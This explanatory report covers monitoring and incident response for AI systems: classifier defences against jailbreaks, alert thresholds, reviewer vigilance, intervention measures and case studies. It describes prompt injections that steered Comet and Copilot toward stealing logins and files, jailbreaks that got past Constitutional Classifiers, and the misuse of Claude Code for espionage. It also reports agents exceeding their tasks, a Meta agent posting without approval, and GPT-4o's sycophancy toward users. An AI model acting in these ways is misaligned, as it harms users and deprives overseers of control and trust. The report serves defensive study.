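Poisoning does harm only once the system learns from the poisoned data, so operators often have longer to detect it. Suppose an email provider receives a million "not spam" reports a week and retrains its filter on them every Sunday. A spammer with 500 accounts submits 20 false reports from each. These 10,000 reports are only 1% of the total, so a drift test on all the reports may well miss them. But they could be nearly all the reports about the spammer's own addresses, so counting reports by the email's sender would reveal them at once. The provider can wait until Saturday night to run this count, because the reports don't affect the filter until Sunday.

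Once a spam filter has been retrained on data a spammer has poisoned, the attack is much harder to detect, because the filter makes mistakes only on the spammer's mail. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, lists poisoning among the attacks on models being built and PRADA among the defences for models in use. That division doesn't fit systems that keep learning from live data, because every user can contribute to the next version of the model.

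Hidden instructions, also called prompt injections, can do harm within seconds. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two cases. Text hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's agent Comet to go to the user's banking site and extract login details. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, a flaw allowed an attacker to instruct the assistant by email to pass on the user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything.

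The user's request was harmless in both cases, so a monitor has to compare it with the agent's actions, as with any agent that exceeds its task. If someone asks for a summary of a web page and the agent opens a bank's login page, the mismatch is obvious. But if the monitor raises a flag only after the agent has passed on the password or the files, the detection gain for that user is zero.

Detecting an attack on one user can still protect others. An attacker may put the same text into thousands of emails, and once staff know the text, they can search the logs of other sessions for it.

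### Classifiers that read prompts and answers as they appear

Stateful detectors need a series of requests to detect an attack, but a single answer from a chatbot may contain dangerous instructions. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, and attackers respond with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the refusal. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because they work for most forbidden questions in a field. Someone without expertise could use one at every step of a long project, such as making a chemical weapon.

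*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around its Claude models. It starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is permitted and forbidden. The rules might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes many example prompts and answers for these rules, and software translates and rephrases them for variety. Engineers train two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

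When a response is stopped partway through, the user keeps whatever has already appeared, so even short delays matter. In one test, the classifier flagged harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, which made it seem that the tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The system needed 23.7% more computing, and the share of ordinary conversations in which Claude refused to answer rose by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, which could be due to chance.

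People come up with attacks that a fixed set of prompts doesn't include. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break the system, and 339 people tried in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The rules favoured the attackers, who got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged throughout. Anthropic points out that in normal use it could look for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers.

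Tracking blocked attempts by account would add stateful detection to a check that otherwise treats each exchange separately, and the benefit could be large. Suppose each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then has an 89% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to 20%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and can open new accounts, but a long search for a jailbreak still leaves a record of blocked requests.

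The 2026 version checks each answer together with the question, because an answer may look harmless by itself but be dangerous given what the user asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes combining this with an activation probe to save computing. The probe runs on every exchange and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the software combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

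The table compares this system with the first generation and two intermediate designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Extra computing (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
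| First generation | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses, which makes it practical to check every exchange.

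The evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation system. If the final system were no better than the first, there would still be about a 12% chance of their finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final system. But testers in the paid programme hadn't found one in the two-classifier design either, and experts working outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

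Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts by human testers, and around 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Combining a probe with a classifier lowered the rate further. These attacks were different from the 10,000 generated prompts behind the 4.4% figure, so there is no new figure directly comparable with it.

The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the earlier 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the new system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's decisions don't affect users. That rate is one exchange in 2,000, or about 1,000 a day for a service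 with 2 million daily exchanges. Some of the refused requests were probably dangerous, so the false-positive rate should be lower still.

### An espionage campaign in September 2025

These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking is harder to recognise from one exchange, because the person who asks for a scan of a company's network may work for that company. A provider often has to look at many sessions, and sometimes many accounts, before it can tell a security test from a crime.

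*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and later identified it as an espionage campaign. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic closed the accounts, added defences to flag similar attacks, and made the campaign public on 13 November. Unlike the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents exceeded their task, this campaign involved people deliberately misusing an agent.

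Some break-ins succeeded, so the monitoring prevented only part of the harm. The benefit of live detection depends on how many more organisations the attackers would have entered if Anthropic had found the activity only in a later review. How long detection took depends on when the attackers sent their first request, which could have been long before September.

When attackers use an AI model against several organisations, each organisation can see only the attempts on its own network, while the model's provider can see the same accounts working on one target after another. The provider can interrupt all the attacks at once by closing those accounts. But the attackers can move to another provider, or to an open-weight model on their own computers, which no provider monitors.

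Anthropic labelled this campaign GTG-1002. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 codes of the same type under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. A large provider now seems to find organised misuse regularly, although the codes cover only the cases it found.

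## Setting alerts and building a dashboard people can use

Hacking campaigns and escaping agents are rare, so even a good monitor mostly flags harmless sessions. Suppose a provider handles a million agent sessions a day and 10 of them are bad. Its monitor flags 95% of bad sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 bad sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of its flags are correct.

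### How a second stage raises precision

A better detection rate would hardly help. If the monitor flagged all 10 bad sessions, its precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.7%. The reason is easier to see in odds:

odds that a flag is real = odds that a session is bad × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

The odds that a session is bad are about 1 to 100,000. An alert from the monitor multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.001, or 950, which raises them to about 1 to 105.

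A second stage, such as a reviewer model that reads only the flagged sessions, again multiplies the odds that a flag is real. If it passes on 95% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, it multiplies those odds by 95. Staff then receive about nine real flags and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 47%. The two stages together detect 90% of the bad sessions, down from 95% with the first stage alone.

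The 1% is the hardest of these figures to achieve. A harmless session that the first stage flags often looks like an attack, so the second stage may well flag it too. If the second stage flagged 10% of these harmless sessions, precision would be only 8%. Engineers therefore have to test the second stage on sessions that the first has flagged, because results on ordinary sessions would be too optimistic.

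Such lookalikes can make up most of what a detector flags. Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, built a detector for people who misuse agents to attack computer systems. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data. They confirmed 21 as real detections, classed two as candidates, and set aside 26 that needed more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work, such as checking permissions or looking for weaknesses in the company's defences.

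Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case is real. These figures come from the vendor, Snowflake, which warns that they don't measure the detector's accuracy in production. The review included only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how many bad sessions the detector missed.

Snowflake separately reports 98.2% accuracy for the fast models it is working with, but doesn't describe the mix of sessions behind the figure. Accuracy means little when problems are this rare. In the example above, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

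### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors score each session, and engineers choose the cutoff score above which staff review it. Suppose each review takes 12 minutes and costs $20, and a provider with a million sessions a day can choose between three cutoffs.

| Setting | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Reading time per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 10 | 3 hours | $320 |
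| Middle | 8 of 10 | 50 | 12 hours | $1,160 |
| Loose | 9.5 of 10 | 1,000 | 202 hours | $20,190 |

Three reviewers who each spend four hours a day on flags can together read 60 sessions a day, just enough for the middle setting. They need some slack, because flags arrive unevenly and an attack can produce many at once. A team that runs at full capacity on an average day will build up a backlog on busy days, which adds to the delay before anyone acts.

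Counting the cost of missed bad sessions may change which setting is best. Moving from the strict setting to the middle one costs $840 a day and finds two more bad sessions, or $420 for each. Moving from middle to loose finds 1.5 more a day at about $12,700 each. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if a missed session costs between $420 and $12,700. That cost should include only the harm that a quick response would have prevented.

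If a miss costs $50,000, the loose setting is worth paying for even though more than 99% of its flags are false. But reviewing those flags would take about 50 people, so the provider would do better to add a second stage. Low precision is a reason to ignore a monitor only when staff can't read all the flags, or read them so quickly that they stop noticing the real ones.

The detection rates are the least reliable numbers in this calculation because misses are hard to count on real traffic. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation with a much lower detection rate and see whether the choice changes.

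### Severity levels and paging

Staff see a flag if it passes a threshold, and its severity level determines how soon they see it. The level should depend on how much harm could follow and how much time is left to prevent it. A monitor's confidence is a poor guide to either, and Snowflake found that it doesn't substitute well for context. An operator of agents might use four levels.

| Level | Example | Response |
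|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent reaches the internet from a sealed environment | Page someone at any hour |
| High | An agent tries a password that its task didn't include, and the login fails | Security staff look within an hour during the working day |
| Medium | An agent reads files that seem unrelated to the request | A reviewer reads the session the same day |
| Low | Attempts to edit protected files rise slightly over a month | The change appears on a chart, and nobody receives a message |

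Night-time pages need far higher precision than a daytime queue. The two-stage monitor described above sends staff 19 flags a day, which three reviewers can read in about an hour and a quarter each. If it paged someone for every flag, they would wake about six times in an eight-hour night, and about half the pages would be false. To limit false pages to one a month, the two stages together would have to wrongly flag only one harmless session in 10 million, rather than the current one in 100,000.

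Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its work. Only the training of its most advanced models can trigger a page at any hour. Other traffic triggers pages only during working hours, and internal use of Codex triggers none. Where paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

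If working hours cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, nobody is paged about that other traffic for about three-quarters of the week. An alert at five on a Friday afternoon could wait 64 hours. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. With that safeguard, a false alarm at night would interrupt a job without waking anyone.

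Practitioners describe the same problem with ordinary predictive models. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 people who build or use monitoring tools. One imagined a midnight call about drift and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad." Others complained of alerts about harmless seasonal changes, such as heavier use of an app at weekends. They asked for alerts they could understand easily and act on. Two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The study reports what people wanted but did not test whether it would help.

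One team in focus groups run by Leest and colleagues reduced false alarms by treating a change as important only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the model's predictions. If two independent signals each raise a false alarm on 5% of days, both do so on only 0.25% of days. But if each detects 80% of real faults, requiring both catches only 64%. An operator might require two signals to page someone and one to add an alert to the daytime queue.

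The wording of an alert also matters. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, explains that a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the agent or the user broke a rule. "Agent copied a customer list to an outside address" is therefore a better alert than "malicious agent detected", which gives the reader a verdict that may be wrong and nothing specific to check. After its review, Snowflake decided to put four facts at the top of each case before escalating it: who owned the work, whether they had authorised it, what they had asked for and what effect the agent's actions had. A reviewer who has to search for those facts will spend much of the 12 minutes doing so.

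### A dashboard for a loan model

The person who receives an alert needs to see what has changed, who is affected and how they can respond. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse 2,000 loan applications a day. After a faulty update on Monday morning, the lender's mobile app stops sending many applicants' incomes. At ten on Tuesday, the dashboard might look like this.

| Panel | Contents |
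|---|---|
| Current state | Degraded. In the past 24 hours the model approved 58.5% of 2,000 applications |
| Change from baseline | 1.5 percentage points below the usual rate for this day of the week, which is 60% |
| Uncertainty | Approval rate accurate to about 2 points either way. Accuracy of decisions unknown, because few borrowers have had time to repay or default |
| Affected groups | Mobile app: 30% approved, give or take 9 points, from 100 applications. All others: 60% approved |
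| Model version | Version 14 of the model, unchanged for 23 days. Mobile app updated on Monday at 09:40 |
| Data freshness | Applications two minutes old. Credit records six hours old, with a limit of 24 hours |
| Open alerts | One, high severity: income missing from most mobile applications. Opened at 09:20, assigned to the engineer on duty |
| Action available | Send mobile applications to a loan officer, or restore the previous version of the app. The duty manager can approve either |

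Chance alone could move the overall approval rate by two points, so it gives little reason for concern. The group panel shows the fault: the approval rate for mobile applicants has halved. The margins of error also help staff avoid mistaking chance variation for a fault. In a group of 10 applicants, a rate of 30% would have a margin of about 28 points, too wide to distinguish it from 60%. If the dashboard tests dozens of groups every day, it also needs a correction for repeated tests, as hourly drift tests do.

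The version panel includes the app because the model hasn't changed. Marking the update with a vertical line on the approval chart at 09:40 on Monday would let staff see at a glance that approvals fell afterwards.

The dashboard should show "unknown" in its own colour. If it showed green for accuracy because no alarm had gone off, a manager might reasonably conclude that the decisions were correct when nobody could know yet.

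The last panel should also show how long each action takes. With OpenAI's *Control Room*, for example, staff can halt the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of deciding to do so. A loan officer who takes over the mobile applications may need until the afternoon, and the duty manager should know that before choosing. Some practitioners interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues wanted a monitoring system to suggest actions such as retraining and leave the decision to people.

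### Views for engineers, security staff, domain experts and managers

One screen can't serve everyone who has to deal with the fault. Engineers need to see missing values by column, failed requests, recent software changes and a link to the raw records. With those, an engineer could find within minutes that the gaps began with the new version of the app.

Security staff need to know whether someone caused the gaps on purpose, perhaps to learn how the model treats incomplete applications. Their view should show whether the applications come from thousands of phones or from a few accounts, and whether anyone is repeatedly sending the same application with one detail changed. It should also show who has looked at applicants' records or changed the monitor's settings.

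Loan officers, the domain experts here, need to see individual applications, with the inputs as the model received them and the decision it made. An officer who sees a refusal for a nurse with a steady salary and no debts will notice that something is wrong, even without knowing what a missing value looks like in a database. The view should let the officer mark the decision as wrong, which also gives engineers an early label while they wait for repayment data.

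Managers need to know that the lender is refusing about 30 more mobile applicants a day than usual, when this began, who is working on it and what decision the team needs from them. They rarely need names or incomes, and leaving those out protects applicants' privacy. Shergadwala and colleagues suggest automatically generating reports in plain language for readers without technical training. Those reports should keep the margins of error, because "approvals are down" is a much stronger claim than the overall figure supports.

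All four views should use the same time period, case number and definitions. Leest and colleagues found that data scientists and business staff could disagree about what counted as a correct model. Data scientists considered predictions correct if they matched the true frequency in the population, for example 10%, while business staff wanted the model to trigger a certain number of actions. The lender's data scientists could therefore report that the model is working while its managers report that it is failing, and both would be right by their own definitions. Writing the definition beside each figure lets people see what they disagree about, though it won't settle the disagreement.

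### How dashboards mislead

The overall approval rate hid the fault because mobile applicants were only 5% of the total. An average can also hide errors in much larger groups if they offset each other. Leest and colleagues describe a case in which some groups of customers had more false positives and others more missed cases. If the two roughly cancel out, the share of positive predictions stays about the same while the model gets worse for every group. The team traced the problem to an outage in an upstream system, and the change in every group was an early sign that the fault was internal.

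A chart can look stable because its data has stopped updating. If the credit records stop arriving on Friday and the software keeps using the last file, charts of those records will show nothing unusual on Monday. One participant in the same focus groups recalled a table that hadn't refreshed and had left part of a second table missing. Yet participants in only one of the seven sessions described tracking when the model's input tables were last updated.

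Each panel should show the age of its newest record and turn grey when that age passes a limit. A line that reads "last updated 10:00" may not help, because it often gives the time when the page loaded. The dashboard should also show the monitor's own failures. Snowflake's detector records lost inputs, empty responses and unreadable output as failures. If it counted them as harmless sessions, the dashboard would make the system look safe even when the detector was broken.

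Teams also tend to show what they can easily collect. They can measure server speed every second, but they may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One team interviewed by Leest and colleagues wanted to record customer feedback but had no way to collect it in the product. All 13 practitioners interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues counted performance and drift as part of monitoring, but only five emphasised fairness, bias and model versions. Interviewees mostly connected fairness with regulation. A lender that built its dashboard on those priorities might leave out the group panel that revealed the fault.

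Measures of the reviewers can be just as misleading. A manager can easily count the alerts each person closes in an hour, but reviewers can raise that number fastest by dismissing alerts without reading them. Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review lists human attention among the resources monitoring uses, alongside money and computing. A dashboard could show the demand on attention as the hours of unread flags in the queue.

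### How well people notice an AI's mistakes

People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research on automation, which found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable. They may also lose the practice they need to step in when it fails.

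Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

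In the first round they fixed 10 of 36 silent defects, or 28%. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35, or 51%, in the second round. Seeing the results may have made them more careful, but they had also had more practice, and the study had no comparison group that didn't see the results. The tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the failures, and their confidence stayed high in the second round even though they had just seen their earlier results. An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers to say which of their decisions need rechecking.

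Time was a better sign of whether participants had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects. But it suggests that a count of clicks or keystrokes would be a bad measure of how carefully someone is supervising an agent.

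Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for other kinds of work, a loan officer will judge the loan model's decisions better than someone who uses AI a lot but doesn't know lending.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it needs repeating. The people Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed worried about getting too many alarms, but interviews can't establish how many false alarms it takes before people start to miss real ones.

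Most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks like these, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and research on what people do in real workplaces is only beginning. Participants who know that a researcher is testing their vigilance may also be more careful than usual. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on manipulative websites, tried to avoid this by not telling participants that the study was about manipulation. The participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that uses websites.

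Real monitoring could be harder than the coding experiment, because two-thirds of the participants' tasks contained a fault, while a reviewer may read a hundred harmless sessions before a bad one. It could also be easier, because a good alert points to the suspicious action, and the participants had no such help with silent defects. If reviewers recognised bad sessions as often as the participants recognised faults in their second round, they would identify fewer than five of the nine that the two-stage monitor sends them each day. The whole process would then detect about 46% of bad sessions, although each automated stage has a detection rate of 95%.

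## Stepping in to limit, roll back or stop a system

A reviewer who decides that an alert is real must then choose how to respond. A full stop ends the harm fastest but also halts all of the system's useful work, so operators need milder measures too. The table lists seven measures, from mildest to most severe. The times are rough and assume the operator has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Trigger | Who may order it | Time to take effect | What it breaks |
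|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | A weak signal, such as a few odd tool calls | Any reviewer | Minutes | Nothing for users, but it takes up reviewers' time |
| Slowing requests | One account sends thousands of similar inputs | Software, or the engineer on duty | Seconds | Harmless heavy users have to wait |
| Human approval | An agent starts to take actions that are hard to undo, such as payments | The engineer on duty | Minutes | Work stops whenever nobody is there to approve it |
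| Removing a tool or permission | An agent uses a tool for something outside its task | Security staff | Seconds to minutes | Every task that needs the tool fails |
| Switching to a simpler system | The model is unreliable, but the service has to continue | The duty manager | Minutes, if the simpler system is ready | Decisions become slower or less accurate |
| Rollback | A fault began soon after a new release | The engineer on duty | Minutes to a day | Users lose the release's improvements, and the old version may not be able to read new data |
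| Full stop | Serious harm is under way, or nobody can find the cause of a dangerous fault | Anyone on duty | Seconds | The whole service, and any half-finished work |

Staff don't have to try limiting a system or rolling it back before they stop it. If an agent is copying passwords, they should stop it at once and investigate afterwards. It also makes sense to require less authority to stop a system than to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually loses a few hours of work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the harm.

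Slowing requests can give a person time to respond. If software limited the attacker in the earlier example of 20,000 queries to one query every 10 seconds, the attack would take more than two days. If an operator needed 15 minutes to respond, the attacker could send 90 queries in that time instead of 9,000.

Human approval works only for a small share of an agent's actions. An agent that acts every five seconds would need 720 approvals an hour. At 20 seconds per request, a person would need four hours to review one hour of work, and would soon start approving requests without reading them.

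Removing a permission doesn't take back what an agent has already copied. If the agent has passed a password to other agents, staff have to cancel the password too. Stopping an agent completely is also risky, because an agent that was moving money might have taken it from one account without paying it into the other. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the software complete or undo the current step before it halts.

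After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research work where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. Many training runs and evaluations of GPT-6 Astra were still on hold on 18 August, about a month after the company discovered the attack.

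### Automatic and human action

Software can respond within a second at any hour, but it carries out the same preset response whatever caused the alert. Automatic responses therefore suit cases where the trigger is clear and staff can easily reverse the response. For example, a false alarm from an hourly limit on the number of payments an agent may make only delays some payments.

A person is better than software at decisions that depend on context. Most of the sessions that Snowflake's detector flagged were authorised security and engineering work, and automatically closing those accounts would have shut out the company's own staff. Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If a bank switches from its fraud model to a few simple rules whenever the model is overloaded, a thief who knows how to get past the rules can overload the model on purpose.

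Software and people can work together, with software taking a temporary step, such as holding a payment, and a person deciding whether to release it. This prevents harm during the time the person takes to respond. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one now interrupts something.

### Small releases and automatic rollback

Engineers can limit the harm from a faulty update by first giving it to a small share of users. A chatbot with 2 million sessions a day might run the new version in 1% of them, or 20,000, and keep the old version for the rest. If 1% of sessions normally end in an error, an equally reliable new version should produce about 200 errors a day, give or take 14. An automatic rule could roll the update back if the count passes 250. An update as reliable as the old version would exceed this limit on fewer than one day in a thousand.

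If the update raised the error rate to 1.5%, it would produce about 300 errors and almost certainly trigger the rollback. By then it would have caused about 100 extra errors, compared with 10,000 if every user had received it. The rule should also compare the new version with the old one on the same day, so that an outage affecting both isn't mistaken for a fault in the update. A rule that software applies every hour needs a stricter limit, for the same reason that hourly drift tests do.

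A small release can't reveal every fault. A failure in one session out of 10,000 would add only two errors to the usual 200. A fault that appears only after a long session or at the end of the month needs a longer trial, however many users take part. The rule can also react only to what it measures, so if it counts software errors, it won't detect that the chatbot has begun to give bad advice.

Rollback also depends on the old version being safe to run. Engineers have to keep that version, test that it still works with current data, and check which version each server is running.

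### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI set two time limits for its monitoring of models in research and training. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.

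An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in that hour. In general,

actions before containment = (time to surface + time to alert + time to decide + time to halt) / time per action.

The 720 actions don't include those taken before the monitor finds anything. If the monitor reads a session only every 30 minutes, an agent could take up to 360 more actions, or 1,080 in total. If the monitor misses the first suspicious step and recognises a later one, the total could be much higher. A hundred agents working together at the same speed would take 72,000 actions in the hour.

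These are upper limits, and staff may respond much sooner, as they did in the September 2026 case. But the rule is better suited to attacks that take many hours, like the one on Hugging Face, than to harm an agent can do in a few actions.

The most important part of the rule is that when staff are unsure about an alert, the activity should stop unless someone proves that the alert is false. Many organisations instead keep a system running until someone proves that it is dangerous.

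The pause still depends on people. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new procedures call for an immediate pause, while OpenAI writes that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". If nobody answers the page, the activity continues. The automatic pause OpenAI was reportedly developing would fill this gap.

Only a decision should cancel such a timer, since a sleepy engineer may acknowledge a page and go back to sleep. The timer should also run outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't change it. Pausing the system isn't always the safest default. A hospital that loses its sepsis alerts at night may be worse off than one that gets too many, so its timer might switch to a simpler warning score instead.

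Under OpenAI's rule, the agent keeps working while staff review the alert. Pausing it as soon as the alert arrives would cut the 720 actions to 360, at the price of more needless interruptions. If p is the precision of the alerts, H the harm an agent would do during a review and C the cost of a needless pause, pausing first is worthwhile when

p·H > (1 − p)·C.

H has to be only slightly larger than C at a precision of 47%, as in the earlier example of a two-stage monitor, but 99 times as large at a precision of 1%. Higher precision therefore saves reviewers' time and makes it easier to justify acting before they have finished.

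### Three incidents from onset to containment

The table compares a share-trading fault at the US broker Knight Capital, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and a data exposure at Meta.

| Stage | Knight Capital, 2012 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of harm | Wednesday 1 August, 09:30 | Thursday 24 April | An employee follows an agent's advice |
| First signal | 08:01, before the harm began | Doubts among testers before release | A security alert, time unclear |
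| Decision | During the next 45 minutes | Sunday 27 April | Within about two hours |
| Containment | About 10:15 | Partial late on Sunday, complete on about Tuesday 29 April | About two hours after the onset |
| Slowest step | Reading the first signal; after 09:30, deciding to disconnect | Recognising the fault | Probably noticing the exposure |

Knight's order router was conventional software, not AI, but it acted quickly and without supervision, much as an AI agent can. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US market regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in detail. From 27 July, Knight installed new code in stages for a trading programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Years earlier, engineers had moved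 the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled a customer's order.

From 08:01 on 1 August until the market opened at 09:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, the eighth server repeatedly sent orders without counting how many shares it had already traded.

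Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

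In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

The longest delay was the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market at 09:30. A repair in that time would have cost almost nothing. After the market opened, the delay in disconnecting the router caused the damage. Staff could see that something was badly wrong without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for them to follow in such an incident. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

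An automatic stop would have suited this fault well. Knight had one for some strategies of one trading group, but none for the router. Software could have compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered, and halted the router when the two didn't match. The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so about 90,000 would have gone through even if someone had taken only a minute to disconnect it. Releasing the code in stages probably didn't help, because customers couldn't use the new programme until 1 August.

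OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of automated evaluations and a small trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released the update.

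The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

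OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognise that the update was sycophantic, and another day to roll it back. A faster rollback would have saved at most a day. A smaller first release wouldn't have been enough either, because participants in OpenAI's small trial had liked the new version. Users often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so a rollback rule based on ratings might have left the update in place. OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company has since promised to add one, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

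The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the colleague followed the agent's advice, which led to some engineers gaining access to systems they weren't allowed to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and a source told The Information there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

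Srikumar and Nguyen write that the data was exposed for two hours before anyone caught it, which would make noticing the exposure the slowest step. The evidence is weaker than in the other two cases because the accounts don't separate detection from repair. According to Meta's internal report, unspecified problems besides the agent's advice contributed to the breach.

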